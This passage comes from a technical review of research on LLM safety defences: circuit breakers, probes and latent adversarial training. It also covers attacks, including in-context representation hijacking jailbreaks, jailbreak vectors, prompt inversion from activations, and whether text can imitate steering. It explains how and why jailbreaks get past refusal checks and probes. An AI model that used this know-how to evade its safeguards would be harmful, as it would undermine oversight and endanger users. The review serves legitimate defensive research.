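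Zou and colleagues tested two chat models in ten settings, from plain harmful requests to direct edits of the activations. On average, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model complied with 77% of harmful requests before circuit-breaker training and 10% after it. A version of the same model trained against one specific attack complied with 32%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average fell from 38% to 4%. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%.

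They also compared circuit breakers with probes that stopped a reply as soon as any token looked harmful. The table gives averages over five of the settings.

| Defence | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: ordinary requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
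| With a small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The better probe came fairly close to matching circuit breakers, with about the same rate of unnecessary refusals. That rate had nearly tripled for the Llama model, an increase that didn't show up in the tests of general ability. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the attackers in this comparison didn't know about the probes or try to evade them. They attributed the probes' success largely to checking every token of the reply, since an attacker would have to keep the activations inconspicuous throughout.

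The method's protection depends on its training examples, although Zou and colleagues described it as "attack-agnostic". When they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model's protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training category.

The rerouting loss applies only to the activations that the circuit-breaker texts produce at the layers chosen for training. If other activations could lead to the same harmful reply, the loss would affect them only if the training generalised to them. The retain loss would tend to preserve any that resembled the activations for ordinary conversation.

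The rerouting loss also doesn't determine where the activations should go, because any direction perpendicular to the original one satisfies it. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that models with circuit breakers can respond to disguised harmful requests with repeated or meaningless words, rather than a harmful answer or a clear refusal.

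*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) re-tested the defence and concluded that the original tests may have overestimated its resistance to attackers who can edit the vectors of the input tokens. Such edits need write access to those vectors, so the result doesn't show that text alone could get past the defence.

Yang and colleagues questioned whether any method can cleanly remove a harmful concept from a model's activations. They tested methods that learn small edits to activations, which often failed on kinds of disguised request not seen in training. In their plots, a curved boundary separated the activations for disguised harmful requests from those for harmless requests, so an edit along a few fixed directions would miss some harmful activations or damage harmless ones.

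They also state a theorem that removing a concept completely always does at least as much damage as erasing everything else in the activation. This is too strong as written. If one number in an activation encoded only harmfulness and another encoded only an unrelated topic, fixing the first at its average would remove the harmfulness and keep the topic. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that real models don't separate the two this cleanly.

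### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training trains a model to behave well on attack inputs, but the model may learn to resist only those attacks. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed the model's activations instead of its inputs. They argued that a developer may not know which inputs cause a failure, but the activations hold the more abstract concepts that the model uses to produce its output. Perturbing them might therefore bring out failures that no known input reveals.

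Their version looked for disturbances that made the model do worse at its task in any way. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed for a specific bad reply. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless reply and a harmful reply, and training alternates between two steps:

Attack: choose δ to minimise loss(harmful reply, given activations h + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

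Defence: change the model's weights to minimise loss(harmless reply, given activations h + δ)

In the first step, an optimiser finds the disturbance δ, within a size limit ε, that makes the harmful reply most probable. In the second, the model learns to give the harmless reply with the disturbance in place. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed the residual stream at four layers spread through the model, at the prompt's token positions only. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary conversations or penalised changes to its behaviour on them.

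They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against five kinds of attack. The original model's failure rates ranged from 9% to 49%. Extra refusal training alone lowered them to between 1% and 14%, and adding adversarial training on both the input vectors and the activations lowered them to 7% or less. The full method reduced the score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, whereas refusal training alone barely changed it. In an older Llama model, the method needed about 700 times less computation than adversarial training on text, because activations are much easier to optimise than tokens.

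Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing the secret triggers that set off these hidden behaviours. Casper and colleagues had earlier reported success with backdoors too.

Because of the size limit, the optimiser searches only within ε of the training prompts' activations, so the training doesn't cover harmful encodings further than that from all of them. It also doesn't cover disturbances at the positions of the reply's tokens, and the optimiser may miss some harmful states even within the region it searches. The model might still generalise to these cases, but the objective doesn't require it to.

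In another respect the training covers more than it needs to, because the optimiser can use activations that no text can produce. If most of the harmful activations that text can produce lie within the limit, training against this wider set could protect the model from them without anyone finding the inputs that cause them. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how many of those harmful activations the training covers, and they still found some prompts by hand that got past their trained Llama model.

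## December 2025: context that changes a word's internal meaning

A defence that reads or retrains activations works only if harmful requests produce recognisable activations at the layers it covers. Context can prevent this, because a language model's activations for a word depend on the text before it. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) reported in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that context can give a harmless word the internal meaning of a harmful one, and that chat models then often answered requests they would normally refuse. In the model they studied most closely, the new meaning appeared only partway through the layers, so whether a defence detects it may depend on which layers the defence covers.

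### How context changes an activation

A language model starts with the same vector for a token wherever the token appears. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. In simplified form, one attention head computes this at position t:

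output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

The head computes each vector v from the activation at one position. The weights α add up to 1 and set how much each position contributes. The word "bank" therefore has different activations after "river" than after "savings".

Context can even give a word a meaning it has nowhere else. In a harmless example, Yona and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage in which people baked, decorated and ate a "zebra". The passage never defined the word, but when asked how to make a zebra, ChatGPT gave a cake recipe.

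Such a change can take several layers, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. An early layer might add information about baking to each "zebra" that follows the word "baked". A later layer can then collect this information from the earlier uses of "zebra" and add it to the one in the question.

Suppose the activation for the last "zebra" had only two numbers, one for the animal and one for cake. It starts at (1, 0), and each layer adds (−0.1, 0.15). After two layers it is (0.8, 0.3), which still mostly represents the animal. After four layers it is (0.6, 0.6), and after eight it is (0.2, 1.2), which mostly represents cake. A classifier that read only the second layer would miss the change. Real layers don't all add the same vector, so the change may be much less uniform.

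In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how the amount of context affects such changes. They labelled a network of points with ordinary words and prompted a model with the words along walks from point to point. As the context grew, the words' activations suddenly rearranged to match the network. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new arrangement was present but did not displace the old one. An activation can therefore carry an old and a new meaning at once.

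### Reading an activation as words

Yona and colleagues followed the change with two tools that translate activations into words. The logit lens borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer, a model multiplies the activation by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to the activation h from an earlier layer:

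scores = W_U h

The tokens with the highest scores serve as a rough description of the activation.

This assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last layer. In the example above, suppose an early layer stored cake in the first number and the animal in the second, while the last layer did the opposite. The lens would then output "zebra" for an activation that represents cake. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

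Later versions try to correct for the difference in format. The tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer, but because it is trained to match the model's final output, it can skip intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's present and later output, averaged over many texts. Its readings are still mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

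Patchscopes uses the whole model to translate an activation into words. A researcher copies an activation from the prompt under study into a second prompt that lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The copied activation takes the place of the last word, and the model completes the pattern by producing a word. If it produces "cake", the activation contained enough information to identify cake.

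The second prompt can distort the result, because the copied activation may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings. Yona and colleagues inserted the activations before the first layer, so the model processed them through all its layers again. They found that activations from early layers mostly yielded the current word, while those from later layers increasingly yielded the next word. The most faithful reading was often among the ten most likely ones but not the first. They corrected for part of this by comparing each word's probability with and without the inserted activation.

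Neither tool shows that the model uses what a researcher can read in its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on a task like Park and colleagues'. The models reliably named a valid next word when they had to continue the sequence immediately, but struggled when a few formatting tokens came in between, even though they represented the new arrangement of words about equally well in both conditions. In Yona and colleagues' experiments, however, the models' replies show that they acted on the substituted meaning.

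### The measurements

For their main measurement, Yona and colleagues used Patchscopes on a 32-layer Llama 3 chat model with eight billion parameters. They took 29 harmful requests in which context had given a harmless word a harmful meaning, and read that word's activation at every layer. On average, the ordinary meaning scored high in the early layers and then declined, while the substituted meaning started low and rose clearly in the later layers.

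They also found that editing the refusal direction controlled refusals most effectively at layer 12, where the ordinary meaning still dominated.

The rise in the substituted word's score is stronger evidence of a change in meaning than the fall in the ordinary word's score. Patchscopes tends to get worse at identifying the current word in later layers, so the ordinary word's score would probably have fallen somewhat even if the meaning hadn't changed. That tendency doesn't explain why the score rose for a word that appeared nowhere in the request.

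The logit lens gave weaker support. In one example from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the substituted meaning appeared at the word itself from layer 55. It appeared from layer 40 at the "a" before the word, but there the lens may have picked up the model's prediction of the next word. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the lens did not detect the substituted meaning at any layer. The evidence that the meaning changes after layer 12 therefore depends on Patchscopes.

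All 29 requests were ones the model had failed to refuse. Without refused requests for comparison, the measurement can't show that a late change of meaning causes the failure. The meaning might change just as late when the model does refuse.

The headline success rate was 74%, on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 28% when Yona and colleagues made the harmful requests directly. Another language model scored each reply for how specific and convincing it was, with refusals counting as zero. The rates are averages of those scores, not the share of requests answered. Commercial models had lower rates, at 31% for GPT-4o, 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for o1. The tests also covered a smaller Llama model and four sizes of Gemma 3. The smallest Gemma model often took the substituted word literally.

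All of these models were old by late 2026. Yona and colleagues also show single conversations with somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5, but these don't give a success rate. The researchers informed several leading developers before publishing, so those models may have changed since.

### Checked too early, or only half changed?

Yona and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing refusals. One is that the model checks whether a request is harmful before the word's meaning has changed. They compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a file, someone alters it, and the program then uses the altered file.

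The order of the layers makes this plausible. A computation at layer 12 can use activations from earlier layers, at the current token and the tokens before it, but not from layer 20. If refusal depended only on layer 12, a harmful meaning that emerged at layer 20 would come too late to trigger it.

But the best layer for editing refusal may not be the layer that determines whether the model refuses. An edit at layer 12 carries forward, so it can work even if later layers also contribute to the decision. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip layers to save computation, found evidence that later layers do contribute. A probe could recognise harmful intent at layer 16, yet skipping one later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful reply, and running a skipped layer turned one harmful reply into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change, so the result shows only that later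 layers sometimes affect refusal.

The refusal direction also responds to context, not just to alarming words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared safe and unsafe prompts that shared the word "kill", and their positions along the refusal direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. This doesn't rule out an early check, since recognising a familiar harmless use of "kill" may take fewer layers than working out an entirely new meaning.

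The other explanation is that the word's representation stays a mixture of both meanings. Suppose a model acts on a meaning once its strength exceeds 0.5, but refuses only when a harmful meaning's strength exceeds 1. A harmful meaning at 0.7 would then shape the reply without causing a refusal. The cake recipe suggests such a mixture, because it was for a striped cake. But zebra cake is a real dessert, so the reply may only reflect a familiar recipe.

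Yona and colleagues support this explanation by pointing out that more context made a larger Gemma model refuse more often, perhaps because it strengthened the harmful meaning. But more context might also make the meaning change at an earlier layer, in time for an early check to detect it. The gradual shift in the Patchscopes averages is also inconclusive, because the average over 29 requests would change gradually even if each word's meaning switched abruptly, as long as the switch happened at a different layer for each request.

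Comparing refused and answered requests would help separate the explanations. If the check comes too early, the substituted meaning should appear at earlier layers in the refused requests. If the meaning stays mixed, the substituted meaning should appear at similar layers in both groups but be stronger in the refused requests.

An experimenter with write access could test this more directly by strengthening the substituted meaning only after layer 12. Refusals should return if the mixture was too weak, but not if the model had already completed its check. The experimenter would have to find the direction for that meaning separately at each layer, because directions can change with depth. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for self-harm from an early layer did not carry over to late layers. Yona and colleagues ran neither test, and their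 measurements fit both explanations.

The best place for a probe depends on which explanation is right. If the check comes too early, a probe at a later layer could catch what the model's own refusal mechanism misses. If the meaning stays mixed, a later layer would help less, and developers would need to train the probe on mixed examples or accept more false alarms by lowering its threshold.

A probe on a later layer may still respond to vocabulary instead of meaning. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that a toxicity probe's scores depended largely on a few word-level features from early layers, whichever layer the probe read. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), probes for harmfulness worked best in early to middle layers when the harmless examples were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and at much later layers when they were hard to tell apart. A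 developer who tested only easy examples might therefore choose a layer before the change of meaning.

### A weaker internal sense of harmfulness

Substituting a word is one kind of jailbreak, a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared jailbreaks in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (EACL 2026), drawing on 26 types and 352 harmful requests. Most of their analysis covered four older models that are easy to jailbreak: Qwen1.5, MPT and two sizes of Vicuna.

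They calculated a harmfulness direction with the usual subtraction of averages. They used harmless requests that were rewritten from the harmful ones and kept most of the words and the sentence structure, which reduces the risk that the direction represents phrasing. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the end of each request, with and without a jailbreak.

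Successful jailbreaks clearly lowered this cosine in most of the models, though much less in MPT. But Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the drop and a jailbreak's success rate. The two types that tended to lower the cosine most were not the most successful, and one that lowered it relatively little in Qwen worked on about 96% of requests.

This counts against the simplest threshold account, in which a weaker internal representation of harm always makes refusal less likely. However, Ball and colleagues compared the averages for each type of jailbreak, counting only successful attempts. Within a single type, prompts that weaken the representation more might still be more likely to succeed.

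They also tested whether the drop helps jailbreaks succeed. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activations to get a jailbreak vector. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran usually made the model refuse again, even for jailbreaks of other types. They then repeated the test after removing the harmfulness component from each vector. The table shows how many previously successful jailbreaks still worked.

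| Model | After subtracting a random vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 71% | 5% | 7% |

In the first three models, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harmfulness component, so a weaker representation of harmfulness seems to be an important part of how these jailbreaks work. Even without that component, the vectors did better than random ones, so other factors also contribute. In MPT, removing the component made almost no difference. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 percentage points.

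Ball and colleagues suggest a model may sometimes recognise a harmful request and still not refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found this pattern in a small experiment with unsafe medical requests. For 11 of the 14 requests the model went on to refuse, readings of its internal state showed a safety concern before it began its reply. They showed no such concern for any of 20 harmless requests. In six other cases, the readings showed the same kinds of concern but the model complied, with no sign of refusal in its internal state or its answer.

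Liu, He and colleagues likewise found, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, that signals associated with harmful requests often remained readable in the middle layers when a jailbreak succeeded. A monitor could act on these signals even when the model does not. But the lower cosines that Ball and colleagues measured suggest that many successful jailbreaks also weaken the signal a harmfulness probe would read.

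## 2025 to 2026: which internal states a prompt can produce

When a researcher steers a model, its activations take values that did not come from any text. Whether someone with input-only access could produce the same values depends partly on whether some input x satisfies a(x) = t, where t is the target activation. Two papers gave seemingly conflicting answers because they allow different inputs. One proved that common network designs can reach every target if the input can be any vectors. The other proved that if the input must be text, steered activations almost never equal those of any prompt.

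### Surjective and injective functions

A function is surjective if it reaches every possible output, and injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Squaring is not injective, because 2 and −2 both give 4. Doubling is injective. It is not surjective if only whole numbers are allowed, because no input gives 3, but it is surjective if decimals are allowed too, because every number then has an input, such as 1.5 for 3.

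If a language model were surjective, every activation would have some input that produces it. Different inputs always produce different activations if the model is injective.

### When the input can be any vector

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, analysed the parts of modern networks, assuming that the input can be any vectors. They called a part "almost always" surjective if it is surjective for all but a vanishingly small set of weights.

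| Part of the network | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | No |
| Perceptron that rescales its input and adds its result to the residual stream | Yes |
| Attention | No |
| Attention that rescales its input and adds its result to the residual stream | Yes |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes |

Adding the result to the residual stream makes the difference. Such a part computes

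g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is layer normalisation, the rescaling step, and f is the attention or the perceptron. Rescaling limits the size of f's input, and therefore of its output. Suppose x is a single number, f's output always lies between −5 and 5, and the target is 100. Then g(90) is at most 95 and g(110) is at least 105. Since g has no jumps, some x between 90 and 110 gives exactly 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to vectors of any dimension.

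A transformer is a stack of such parts, and a stack of surjective functions is surjective, so any set of final activations, one per position, can be produced by some input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2 with 45 target texts, including 20 sentences from 2025 news articles that the model could not have seen in training. In every case they found input vectors whose final activations decoded to the target. They could freely choose a separate input vector for each output token, which gives far more control than a prompt does.

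A user who types text can choose only from the fixed vectors that the model assigns to its tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems therefore don't directly apply to prompts. The theorems also don't cover a model that writes a reply step by step. For a simplified version of that process, in which the model's final vector b₁ becomes its next input and produces b₂, they proved that surjectivity always fails. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the two outputs can't be further apart than some constant C:

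‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

No input produces a pair of outputs further apart than this.

Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training is not enough on its own. The theorem offers little support for this claim about chatbots, because it doesn't require the inputs to be text. It applies more directly to image generators that turn a vector of random noise into a picture, if the user can choose the noise. Jiang and Haghtalab also proved a similar result for a type of robot controller: for almost any sequence of actions, there is a sequence of inputs that causes it. But the proof allows the inputs to be any vectors, and real sensors may not be able to produce every vector.

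They also caution that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it. An attacker who aims for a particular output must already know that output, which limits what they could learn from a chatbot this way. It doesn't limit the harm they could do with a drone if they already know which flight path would make it crash.

### When the input is text

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that if training starts from random weights, then with probability 1 different prompts produce different activations at the last token position.

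For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, they consider the squared distance between the activations:

h(θ) = ‖a(s; θ) − a(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero only if the activations are identical. The usual operations in a transformer are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that polynomials also have. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that random weights have zero probability of falling in it. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head focus on the first token that differs.

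Suppose a model had a single weight θ, and two prompts produced the activations θ² and 3θ − 2. The squared difference between them is h(θ) = (θ − 1)²(θ − 2)², so the activations are equal only if θ is 1 or 2. If θ is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it equals 1 or 2 is zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that ordinary training almost surely doesn't move the weights onto the thin set, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from activations to a model's next-token probabilities.

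The restriction to text is essential here too. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that several of a transformer's operations, including rescaling, can turn different vectors into the same one. If arbitrary vectors were allowed as inputs, two of them could therefore be indistinguishable to the model. Token sequences are so sparse among all possible vectors that this almost surely does not happen with text.

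Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, meaning different prompts with the same activation. They compared about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 ordinary texts and found none in any model or layer. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, compared with their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions in more than 343 billion further comparisons.

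The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

Some prompts are also much harder to tell apart by their activations than ordinary texts are. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when one sequence is the same as another but with the last token repeated once more, their final activations become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, under certain conditions. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the activations for two strings of repeated digits was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Adding commas to the strings kept the activations further apart.

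Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the activations still contain the information. That is true in principle, but a probe can detect a difference between activations only if the difference is large enough to survive rounding and in a form the probe can read. A linear probe can therefore miss a harmful request even when the request's activation is unique.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

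If each prompt produces unique activations, someone who obtains the activations may be able to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SIPIT, which needs the activations at every token position of one layer.

The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves to the second position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

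In a test on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average. It used gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and trying them in random order took over an hour. The method also tolerates errors in the observed activations that are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It made no mistakes on two larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

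A service that stores these activations is in effect storing the user's text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection rules should apply. SIPIT can test whether a prompt could have produced a given sequence of activations. If a prompt of the same length did, SIPIT should find a matching token at every position.

### Steered activations almost never equal natural ones

The number of prompts is finite, so the activations they can produce at any layer and token position are separate points in activation space. Mishra and colleagues asked whether adding a steering vector to the activation for one prompt could give exactly the activation for another. They proved three theorems, each for a different kind of steering vector.

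The first is about random vectors. For a vector v, prompts s and s′ and weights θ, they define

g(θ, v) = ‖a(s′; θ) − (a(s; θ) + v)‖²

When v is zero, g equals the function h from Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. Since h is nonzero somewhere, g is too. Because g is also real-analytic, the probability that random weights and a random vector make it zero is 0.

Steering vectors used in practice are usually the difference between average activations for two sets of prompts, so they aren't random and depend on the same weights as the activations they are added to. The second theorem covers these vectors. An average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic, so the same reasoning applies unless the collision happens for every choice of weights.

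If each set contained only one prompt, the steering vector would be a(x) − a(y), and adding it to the activation for y would always give the activation for x. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. The proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions. But chat formatting usually breaks the second condition, because every prompt starts with the same formatting tokens. A slightly different proof could probably cover this case.

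The third theorem covers a steering vector chosen to make the steered activation equal a natural one. Anyone with write access to the activations can do this at one position by using the difference between two prompts' activations there as the vector. But the theorem shows that the same vector almost surely fails to produce a match at the next position.

All three theorems concern adding one fixed vector at every position. Someone with write access could instead add a different vector at each position and so copy another prompt's activations exactly. Those activations would be reachable, because the other prompt produces them.

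### Experiments on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with up to about a billion parameters. They used two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model. When forced to choose the closest token at each position, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, which produced an ordinary, unsteered reply. In the models where steering strength was varied, stronger steering didn't bring the activations closer to those of a different prompt.

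The failure at the first token is weak evidence about text in general. That position has only one reachable state per vocabulary token, about 128,000 for the Llama model, and almost any edit would match none of them. Later positions have far more reachable states, because the activation there also depends on the preceding text. SIPIT also considers only prompts of the same length as the original.

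In the second experiment, Mishra and colleagues used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request, and compared the resulting activations with those from steering. With enough examples the Llama model stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In the other models the distance changed little or grew slightly. Text and steering can therefore have a similar effect on refusal while producing different activations.

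But Mishra and colleagues did not choose the examples to match the steered activations, and a long context changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal. The total distance could therefore grow even if the activations matched closely along the few directions that matter. They also tried other methods, including an automatic prompt optimiser and instructions to copy the steered reply word for word. The Llama model could copy the reply, but its activations still didn't match. They acknowledge that no such search can show that a matching prompt doesn't exist.

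### An exact miss can be very close

The theorems rule out exact matches, which were already extremely unlikely, but a close match can exist without an exact one. For example, if a list contains a trillion evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, a real number picked at random from that range has zero probability of being on the list, but it is always within about a trillionth of a number that is.

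The theorems would hold even if, for every steered activation, some prompt produced an activation extremely close to it. They also hold however weak the steering is. Adding a billionth of a steering vector gives an activation that no prompt can produce exactly, although the model's reply would almost certainly stay the same.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed near misses and that their theorems don't cover rounding, though a Llama model rounded to 4 bits gave similar results in their experiments. But they also write that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. This goes beyond what they proved, because a reply is a sequence of tokens and many different activations lead to the same token. To decide whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering, we would need to know how close the activations have to be and in which directions, which the theorems don't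 cover.

Their recommendation to test write access and input-only access separately does not depend on the theorems. In one of their tests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with latent adversarial training refused every harmful prompt when they asked directly, but only 9% when they steered its activations. They detected refusals by searching for common phrases, so some of the replies to the other 91% may have been useless. A model can therefore refuse plain requests reliably and still be easy to control for someone who can edit its activations.

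### Counting prompts and states

Another approach is to compare the number of prompts with the number of possible activations. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the basic calculation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of 20 tokens is

128,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰²

An activation of 2,048 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, so the number of possible states is

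2³²⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 10⁹⁸⁶⁴

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, prompts of 20 tokens can reach at most about one in 10⁹⁷⁶² of the possible values of a 32,768-bit internal state. Each token carries log₂(128,000), or about 16.97 bits, so the number of possible prompts equals the number of possible states when the prompt has 32,768 / 16.97, or about 1,930 tokens.

Many models accept much longer prompts. There are about 10¹⁰²¹⁴ prompts of 2,000 tokens, more than the number of states, so some of them must produce exactly the same stored activation at the last position. The proof that prompts never collide therefore can't hold exactly for a model with 16-bit activations and a long enough context, although nobody is likely to find such a collision by chance.

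Having more prompts than states doesn't make every state reachable, because the prompts' activations may all fall in a small part of the activation space.

The count also depends on how many positions must match. Steering usually changes the activation at every position. Each extra token adds about 17 bits of choice to the prompt but 32,768 bits to the activations at that layer, so a longer prompt never closes the gap if the activations must match exactly at every position.

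A rough match at one position needs far fewer tokens. If each of the 2,048 numbers only had to fall in the correct one of four ranges, specifying the target would take 4,096 bits, or about 242 tokens. If only ten directions mattered, and each had to fall in the correct one of 16 ranges, it would take 40 bits, or three tokens. Specifying which side of its threshold a linear probe's score should fall on takes one bit. These token counts are the minimum needed to provide enough combinations, and they don't guarantee that any combination reaches the target.

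Kuratov and colleagues' experiments show how far a real model can fall short of such a limit. They worked in the opposite direction, searching for a single input vector that would make a model reproduce a given text. A one-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce up to 512 tokens of a book from one vector of 2,048 numbers, about a quarter of the theoretical limit. A Pythia model with vectors of the same length could reproduce only 160 tokens. The two models' vectors contain the same number of bits, so the difference must come from how the models use them.

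*Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that input vectors of this kind make a model worse at other tasks, which suggests that they don't encode the text's meaning in the usual way. A vector can therefore make a model produce the right words without putting it in the state that those words would produce.

### An edit that has the same effect as a token

An activation that no prompt produces can still affect later computation in the same way that text does. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026), Zhu and Zhu proved that, for a single attention head, changing an existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

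An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token. Each token also has a second vector, its key, which helps set the token's weight in the average. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each with weight 1, and their values are 0 and 2. The output is 1. Adding a third token with weight 2 and value 5 raises the output to (0 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3. Editing the second token instead, so that its weight is 3 and its value is 4, gives the same output, (0 + 12) / 4 = 3, because the edited token has the combined effect of the original second token and the third.

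A token's weight and value come from the same activation, so a single displacement r has to set both correctly. Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable r exists if some direction in the activation changes the token's weight without changing its value. The part of r along this direction can then set the weight, while the rest sets the value.

The weights also depend on the query, a vector that the head computes from the activation at the position doing the reading, so a displacement r designed for one query could fail for another. But Zhu and Zhu showed that the same r gives an exact match for every query that differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to two particular vectors. A query with 128 numbers can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. For any other query, the error is at most proportional to its distance from the nearest query that gives an exact match.

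This doesn't contradict Mishra and colleagues. The match is in what other positions read from the edited token, so the token's activation can still differ from that of every natural token. But the result shows that text may be able to produce the effect of an edit even if it can't produce the edited activation.

The theorem covers one head in one layer and assumes the rest of the context stays the same. In a full model, an added token also changes the activations of later tokens at every layer, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim the two methods are equivalent there. Imitating several prompt tokens, or applying the same displacement to several positions, adds constraints and can shrink the family of queries. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error was very small within the family and grew with distance from it. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or edited tokens.

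The displacements in the theorem depend on the prompt, but Zhu and Zhu found that they were highly correlated with ordinary steering vectors. They also found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. This held across four models and tasks including refusal and answer format. If brief steering is often enough, a prompt might not have to match the steered activations at every position to have a similar effect.

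However, the theorem shows how to find an edit that imitates a given token. Someone who controls only the input must do the reverse and find tokens that imitate a given steering vector, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such tokens exist.

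## 2026: text crafted to imitate or redirect a steering vector

The theorems leave open whether ordinary tokens can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. Akar tested this in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, dated August 2026, by searching for text that brings small chat models' activations close to those a steering vector would cause. Text found this way usually made the models answer in German, but it was much less successful at making them answer harmful requests.

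### Turning a steering vector into a target

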